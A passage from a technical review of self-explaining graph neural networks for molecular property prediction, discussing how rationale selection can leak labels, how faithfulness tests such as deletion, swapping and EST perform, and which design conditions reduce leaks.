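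Replacement might even encourage the leak. Suppose again that the training mutagens happen to carry a methyl group opposite the nitro group. A predictor that relies on the methyl signal in the environment vector will often be wrong, because that vector now comes from another molecule. The methyl signal in the nitrogen's vector still comes from the right molecule, so it remains a reliable shortcut. Liu and colleagues did not test whether this happens.

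A swap in the graph itself would be stricter, because message passing would then run on the new combination. Wang and colleagues make a related point about GRBE, which builds actual graphs. They argue that a model can no longer selectively delete parts of the rationale's structure once message passing has turned it into vectors.

### The case for keeping context

Liu and colleagues regard the context as a strength and blame its loss for DIR's weak predictions. This is chemically reasonable, because a nitro group on a benzene ring can behave differently from one on a carbon chain, and a network that receives only O–N–O may be unable to distinguish them.

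*Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this view. One of the models tested, CIGA, can give its classifier either the selector's vectors, which come from the whole graph, or the original features. Switching to the original features reduced accuracy from 69% to 49% on LBAPcore, a drug-binding dataset, but raised it from 46% to 53% on a synthetic dataset. However, LBAPcore may be a poor fit for small rationales, since an ordinary GIN scored 69.7% there and the models' explanations tended to give the whole molecule similar scores.

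Context can be a good reason to use these vectors, but if the ring affects the prediction through the nitrogen's vector, a drawing of only N, Oa and Ob leaves out part of what the prediction is based on.

*Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) offers a compromise for explaining trained networks. It follows the paths along which messages travel and discounts a path each time it steps outside the subgraph, which keeps some context and makes its weight explicit. With a discount factor of 0.5, C1's contribution in the first example would count for half, giving a total of 17.5.

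### Labels hidden in the choice of subgraph

Edge selection can also leak the label, even with strict re-encoding, because the selector runs on the whole molecule before it chooses any bonds. Suppose every molecule in a dataset contains a C–C bond and a C–O bond. The selector could predict whether a molecule is toxic, then select a C–O bond if it is and a C–C bond if it isn't. The classifier would then predict toxicity perfectly from a single bond. But every molecule has that type of bond, so highlighting it wouldn't show what the selector used.

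Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, prove that GSAT and four similar models can achieve the lowest possible error while highlighting a subgraph that leaves out what they used to predict the label. The proof requires a set of nodes that occur in every graph, one for each class. In their synthetic dataset RBGV, the label depends on whether red or blue nodes are more numerous, and every graph also has one green and one violet node. A model can highlight the green node for one class and the violet node for the other, and still classify every graph correctly.

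They also trained models to do this on purpose, with an extra loss that rewards high scores on chosen, irrelevant nodes. On MUTAG, accuracy hardly changed. GSAT reached 79.6%, compared with 80.6% after normal training, and DIR reached 77.5%, compared with 76.1%. The explanations matched the chosen nodes closely, with F1 scores of 95.0 and 92.6. (Their version of DIR selects nodes, but they note that the analysis also applies to edge scores.)

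In another experiment, models highlighted almost exactly the substructure people would expect, but they also relied on attributes outside it. So high scores for recovering known functional groups can be misleading in practice too.

### Keep it, delete it, or change the rest

Faithfulness tests alter the graph and measure how the prediction changes. Suppose a network gives 4-nitrotoluene a probability of 0.90 of being a mutagen. A probability of 0.85 for the nitro group alone suggests that the group is sufficient for the prediction, and a fall to 0.30 when the group is removed suggests that it is necessary. If the network relied on the methyl carbon instead, it might give the nitro group alone only 0.20, and the nitro group would fail the first test. A third test keeps the rationale and changes the rest of the graph, either by removing random edges or by substituting part of another graph.

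*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) took its measures of sufficiency and necessity from causal inference and argued that a good explanation needs both. But the two can conflict. In p-dinitrobenzene, either nitro group is sufficient to show that the molecule contains one, but neither is necessary, because the other remains if one is deleted.

Deletion is also a poor way to check whether an explanation is too large. *Reconsidering Faithfulness* compared GSAT explanations containing the top 30% and the top 90% of edges. A common necessity score, which removes each edge of the explanation with a fixed probability, was 18 for the smaller explanations and 21 for the larger. A version that removes a fixed number of edges fell from 54 to 34, so it did penalise the unnecessary edges. The problem matters for DIR's rationales on the HIV molecules, which contain 80% of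 the bonds, because deleting that much of a molecule would change many predictions regardless of what the network had used.

Azzolin and colleagues evaluated the tests on the manipulated models because those models' explanations are known to be unfaithful. The table shows the share of GSAT's unfaithful explanations that each test rejected. Their own test, EST, tries up to 50 graphs between the explanation and the full graph, and rejects the explanation if any of them changes the prediction.

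| Test | RBGV | MUTAG |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the explanation | 12% | 21% |
| Delete the explanation | 15% | 5% |
| Remove random edges from the rest | 11% | 70% |
| Swap the rest with another graph's | 3% | 99% |
| EST | 49% | 94% |

The test that deletes the explanation rejected only 5% of explanations on MUTAG because the classifier still needs the highlighted nodes as a code, even though they contain no information about the molecule's class. The test that keeps only the explanation can also fail. If only the green node remains in an RBGV graph, the red and blue counts tie at zero, so the selector chooses green again. The swap test did best on MUTAG, but it also rejected explanations that contained all the relevant information. EST avoided that error in the reported check, but it can still reject a faithful explanation when an intermediate graph is unusual, and it can't detect superfluous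 parts.

False explanations can also arise without manipulation. After normal training, with settings that favoured small explanations, GSAT reached 80.6% accuracy on MUTAG, but EST rejected 64.5% of its explanations. The drawings highlighted single atoms that barely distinguish the classes, not functional groups. By contrast, GSAT's explanation AUC on MUTAG was 99.6 in Miao and colleagues' experiments, which used different settings and scored only mutagens that contain NO2 or NH2.

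The proof does not cover DIR, but DIR behaved similarly on a dataset of sentences. It reached 82.5% accuracy with only 10% of the nodes in its rationale, but its drawings highlighted punctuation and stop words, and EST rejected about half of its explanations. On MUTAG, DIR could not learn the task under a 1% limit, so there is no comparable result for its molecular rationales. GSAT passed every test on the sentence dataset by selecting the entire graph, which is a faithful but uninformative explanation.

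Another check is to run a model on its own rationale. If the rationale preserves everything relevant, the second run should select the same subgraph. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) reports that existing self-explaining models often select a different one, although the important edges stay fairly stable on datasets with known rationales. DIR would fail this check by construction because it keeps a fixed fraction r of the bonds it is given. At r = 0.8, its second rationale would keep 80% of the first, or 64% of the original bonds.

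### When the cut molecule is the problem

All these tests run the network on graphs that may be very different from its training data. O–N–O is not a complete molecule, so an odd prediction for it could be caused by the unfamiliar input rather than by missing evidence. *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (2020), which introduced GraphMask, warned that a network trained on nodes with many neighbours may become unstable when nodes have few. GraphMask therefore replaces a removed message with a learned baseline instead of deleting the edge.

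*AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) warns that this problem can still make existing measures of sufficiency and necessity ineffective. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) uses such scores only to compare methods tested with the same changes to the graph.

Bougiatiotis, Kelesis and Paliouras (2026) encountered this difficulty in an edge-removal test in *Improving Molecular Property Prediction in Small Language Models Using Graph-based Tools*. They trained GIN networks on MUTAG and on 1,000 molecules from Tox21, ranked the edges with GNNExplainer, and then removed edges either in order of importance or at random. Removing about 8% of the edges from the top of the ranking reduced accuracy as much as removing about 25% at random, so the ranking had found edges that mattered to the network.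 Accuracy levelled off in both cases after about 25% removal, which they attribute to most of the graphs having become disconnected.

Counting bonds supports that explanation. An average MUTAG molecule has 18 atoms and about 20 bonds, and 18 atoms need at least 17 bonds to stay connected. Removing a quarter of the bonds leaves 15, so the molecule must split into at least three pieces.

Even the early part of the curve is hard to interpret, because random removal matches the number of edges removed but not how much the molecule breaks apart. An explainer that favoured the bonds between rings would look accurate partly because it broke molecules apart sooner. Comparing removals that leave the same number of pieces would control for this.

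One remedy is to fill in the missing values. *Hide&Seek* (2026), a paper about selecting input features in general, proposes drawing them from their distribution given the kept values. The classifier then receives ordinary-looking inputs that don't reveal which part the selector chose. This would also block the code described above. However, the derivation treats the selected set as fixed, while a real selector chooses a different set for each input. For molecules, the method would also need a way to generate realistic structures around a given fragment.

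### Atoms left behind

Deleting a bond leaves its atoms in the graph. *MPGE* (Sarvmaili, 2026) tested how much this matters for a method of the same name, which explains trained GCNs. The method ranks the bonds and keeps the fewest top-ranked ones that preserve the predicted class and at least 80% of the network's confidence in it. On average, it needed only 9% to 16% of the bonds, but every atom stayed in the graph with its features, and the readout still included it.

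Sarvmaili therefore ran two controls in October 2026, using 24 molecules per dataset and three trained networks. The first removed every bond and kept all the atoms. The second kept the selected bonds and removed every atom that wasn't on one of them. The table shows how often the prediction still met the same standard on the four datasets whose edges are chemical bonds.

| Dataset | All atoms, no bonds | Selected bonds and their atoms only |
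|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 73.6% | 37.5% |
| Mutagenicity | 56.9% | 55.6% |
| AIDS | 91.7% | 61.1% |
| BBBP | 48.6% | 38.9% |

On MUTAG, the atoms without any bonds preserved the prediction about twice as often as the highlighted fragment did. The network could often reach its answer from a list of atoms, so it did not need the selected bonds. Random rankings also suggest this on AIDS, where they needed 11.3% of the bonds on average, barely more than MPGE's 10.3%. On BBBP, however, they needed 18.2% compared with MPGE's 8.6%. Some of the failures in the last column may come from the unfamiliar shape of the fragments rather than the missing atoms.

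The leftover atoms also make coherence harder to measure. An average MUTAG explanation keeps two bonds and leaves nearly 15 of the 18 atoms isolated. It has 16 connected pieces if every atom is counted, but about 1.4 if the isolated ones are ignored. The selected bonds also changed with the random seed. The overlap between two explanations of the same prediction from different seeds (shared bonds divided by all bonds in either) averaged 0.25 on MUTAG and 0.06 on AIDS.

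For BBBP, Sarvmaili also searched for connected fragments that pass a standard software check for chemical validity. The search found a sufficient fragment 97.7% of the time, after removing about 20 atoms on average from molecules that typically have 24. These fragments avoid the problem of leftover atoms, but they are so small that the network may have given some of them its default answer, and about three-quarters of BBBP molecules belong to one class.

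GSAT's bond mask has the same weakness, while DIR's rationale includes only the atoms on its selected bonds.

### Designing the leaks out

*Reconsidering Faithfulness* lists four design conditions that help keep outside information from the classifier. The study didn't test GREA or DIR, but the conditions can be applied to both. For DIR, the table uses the version in the GOOD benchmark.

| Condition | GREA | DIR |
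|---|---|---|
| The classifier starts from original features | yes, but on the uncut molecule | no, from the selector's vectors |
| Everything outside the rationale scores exactly 0 | no | yes |
| The readout covers only the rationale | only in proportion to the scores | yes |
| Messages pass only between neighbouring atoms | not with a virtual node | depends on the encoder |

Azzolin and colleagues added missing conditions to existing models and measured faithfulness on a scale from 0 to 100, combining sufficiency and necessity. The next table gives the results for BBBP, with accuracy in brackets. It includes GISST and RAGE, two other self-explaining models.

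| Model | Original | Readout limited to the rationale | Hard scores | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSAT | 27 (79%) | 33 (80%) | 31 (71%) | 33 (73%) |
| GISST | 23 (84%) | 27 (85%) | 19 (83%) | 15 (81%) |
| RAGE | 33 (82%) | 33 (84%) | 46 (84%) | 43 (82%) |

Limiting the readout helped two of the three models slightly and left the third unchanged. Hard scores helped RAGE but hurt GISST, and they lowered GSAT's accuracy by eight points, probably because exact zeros are difficult to train. No version scored above 46. The standard deviations of the faithfulness scores reach 11 points, so the smaller differences may be noise.

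Even if the classifier receives no information from outside the rationale, a change outside the rationale can make the selector choose a different subgraph, which then changes the prediction. For GREA, a useful experiment would hold the atom scores fixed, change atoms outside the rationale and rerun the second network. Low-scoring atoms would need a score of exactly 0, because a soft mask lets them contribute directly. Any change in the prediction made from the rationale vector would then come from the atom vectors and not from a new selection.

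Leaks also undermine the claim that these models ignore shortcuts. Azzolin and colleagues prove that a model can select exactly the right causal subgraph and still respond to the environment if that subgraph isn't strictly sufficient for its prediction. Across three models and three synthetic datasets, models with more faithful and stable rationales showed a smaller change in the probability of the correct label on unfamiliar data (correlation −0.83).

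### The smallest subgraph is not always an explanation

Even a model without leaks may be trained to find the wrong subgraph. In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin and colleagues study GSAT and similar models, assuming perfect accuracy and hard scores. They prove that training is optimal exactly when each explanation is the smallest subgraph that preserves the predicted label. The proof does not cover models with a preset rationale size, such as DIR and GREA.

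For a task such as "does the molecule contain a nitro group?", this is a good target when the answer is yes. The smallest subgraph is one complete nitro group, and adding the rest of the molecule back can't change the answer. But in p-dinitrobenzene, that subgraph would include only one of the two groups, so its necessity would be zero, which makes its overall faithfulness score zero.

When a molecule lacks the pattern and the answer is therefore no, the smallest subgraph that preserves that answer is any single atom. A model could meet its training objective perfectly by highlighting an arbitrary carbon, which may help explain why self-explaining models highlight something even in these molecules.

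Other rules don't correspond to a subgraph. Azzolin and colleagues compare "at least one bond exists" with "every atom has a bond". For any graph that satisfies both rules, a single bond is the smallest explanation of either, so a reader can't tell from the explanation which rule the network learned. They therefore added a second channel to the models, a linear rule on the atom features summed over the whole graph. On the AIDS molecules, GSAT with this channel relied only on the linear rule and reached an F1 of 99, compared with 97 without it. A rule about the number of atoms is enough to classify these molecules perfectly, but highlighting atoms or bonds can't express that rule.
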